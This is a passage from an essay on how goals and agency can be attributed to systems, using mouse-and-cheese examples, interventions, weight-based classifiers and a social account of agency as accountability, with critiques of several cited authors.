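Some of their objections concern extreme cases, such as a mouse searching for cheese where there isn't any. Every strategy is then equally good, so searching looks no different from wandering. They conclude that the measure in bits is too permissive, because all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. But the measure isn't permissive here, since it gives all such behaviour a score of zero. The example does show that a mouse could badly want cheese and still score zero because nothing it does can get any. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal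 needn't mean the goal is absent.

It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, and it may want cheese by itself or only with olives. An experimenter can test each possibility, but there is always another condition that no test has covered. Any description of the goal is therefore incomplete, but that doesn't make it false. If the mouse ignores cream cheese and runs to cheddar, the experimenter has still learned something about what it wants.

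Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which. Calculating the best strategies becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. That limits what an observer can measure, but a fact can exist even if it is impractical to calculate.

They argue against internal measures because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a test that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow may in fact be looking for cheese. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice that tracked their progress through a task, which they take to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

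They support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two sorting tasks. They trained another classifier to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted made-up data points and so, on many accounts, had no goals to find. A different method of reading the weights might also have worked. The cheese channels in Turner and colleagues' maze-running network suggest that some systems can represent a target internally, even if no single method finds such representations in every system.

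### What observers can agree on

Even if every attribution of a goal is relative to a frame, observers can agree on what is true within each frame. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse always goes right. The measure gives 1 bit for getting cheese and 1 bit for reaching the right-hand side, so an onlooker can't choose between these goals. An experimenter then puts the cheese on a random side each time, where the mouse can see it. If the mouse still always goes right, its score for getting cheese falls to 0 and its score for reaching the right-hand side stays at 1. If it follows the cheese, the scores are reversed. Anyone who runs the test will get the same numbers, whichever goal they had in mind.

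Interventions also rule out some of the goals that Abel and colleagues use to show how easily goals can be attributed. They say that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be credited with the goal of doing so. Suppose it does this by running the heater at one fixed level. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the thermostat does not respond. It is therefore not trying to keep the room at 20°, though it could still have the goal of running the heater at that level.

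No experiment can rule out that a system's goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if its own actions can count as the goal. They suggest excluding a system's actions from its possible goals or penalising complicated goals. Both rules are sensible, but the observer chooses them rather than deriving them from the data. The observer also has to think of the right variable, because a system can score low if nobody measured the one it was pursuing.

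Sometimes two descriptions fit every possible experiment on behaviour. With Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed preferences, for example, the mouse may want cheese, or it may hate cheese and always act against its wishes. These descriptions conflict, unlike the labels in the thermometer models, and no larger model of behaviour reconciles them. For Dennett, there need be no further fact about which is correct. Butlin could look to the mouse's history, since what its learning promoted doesn't depend on the observer. Someone else might look for a mechanism that reverses the mouse's preferences. Either description can be used to predict behaviour, but the difference may matter to someone who wants to know whether giving the mouse cheese would be kind.

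### Agency as something people grant

Some social scientists go further and deny that agency is a property of a system. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes machines, in social life. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured."

Timaite and Castelle's account of agency has two parts, which they take from other anthropologists. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to accomplish something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, recognise its right to act and hold it to obligations. They compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and the design of behaviour, but only one included any part of accountability.

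They then ask whether people would blame an AI system for a failure, accept its explanation as a real answer or expect it to return a gift. They argue that talk of AI agency will make sense only when people or the law consistently hold such systems accountable. They also warn that companies could use the word "agent" to shift blame from themselves to their products. They favour licensing to prevent this, and point out that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars.

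This is a strong argument about responsibility, because whether a company or its software should answer for an accident is partly a social decision that an experiment on the software can't settle. The argument is much weaker against the claim that a system has a goal. Timaite and Castelle treat accountability as part of agency, but the rat can stop pressing the lever when it no longer wants the food, even if nobody holds it responsible for anything. If a court held the broken thermostat accountable for the room's temperature, the thermostat still wouldn't respond to the open window. People can also disagree about which machines are agents even if those machines share a property that makes some answers right and others wrong.
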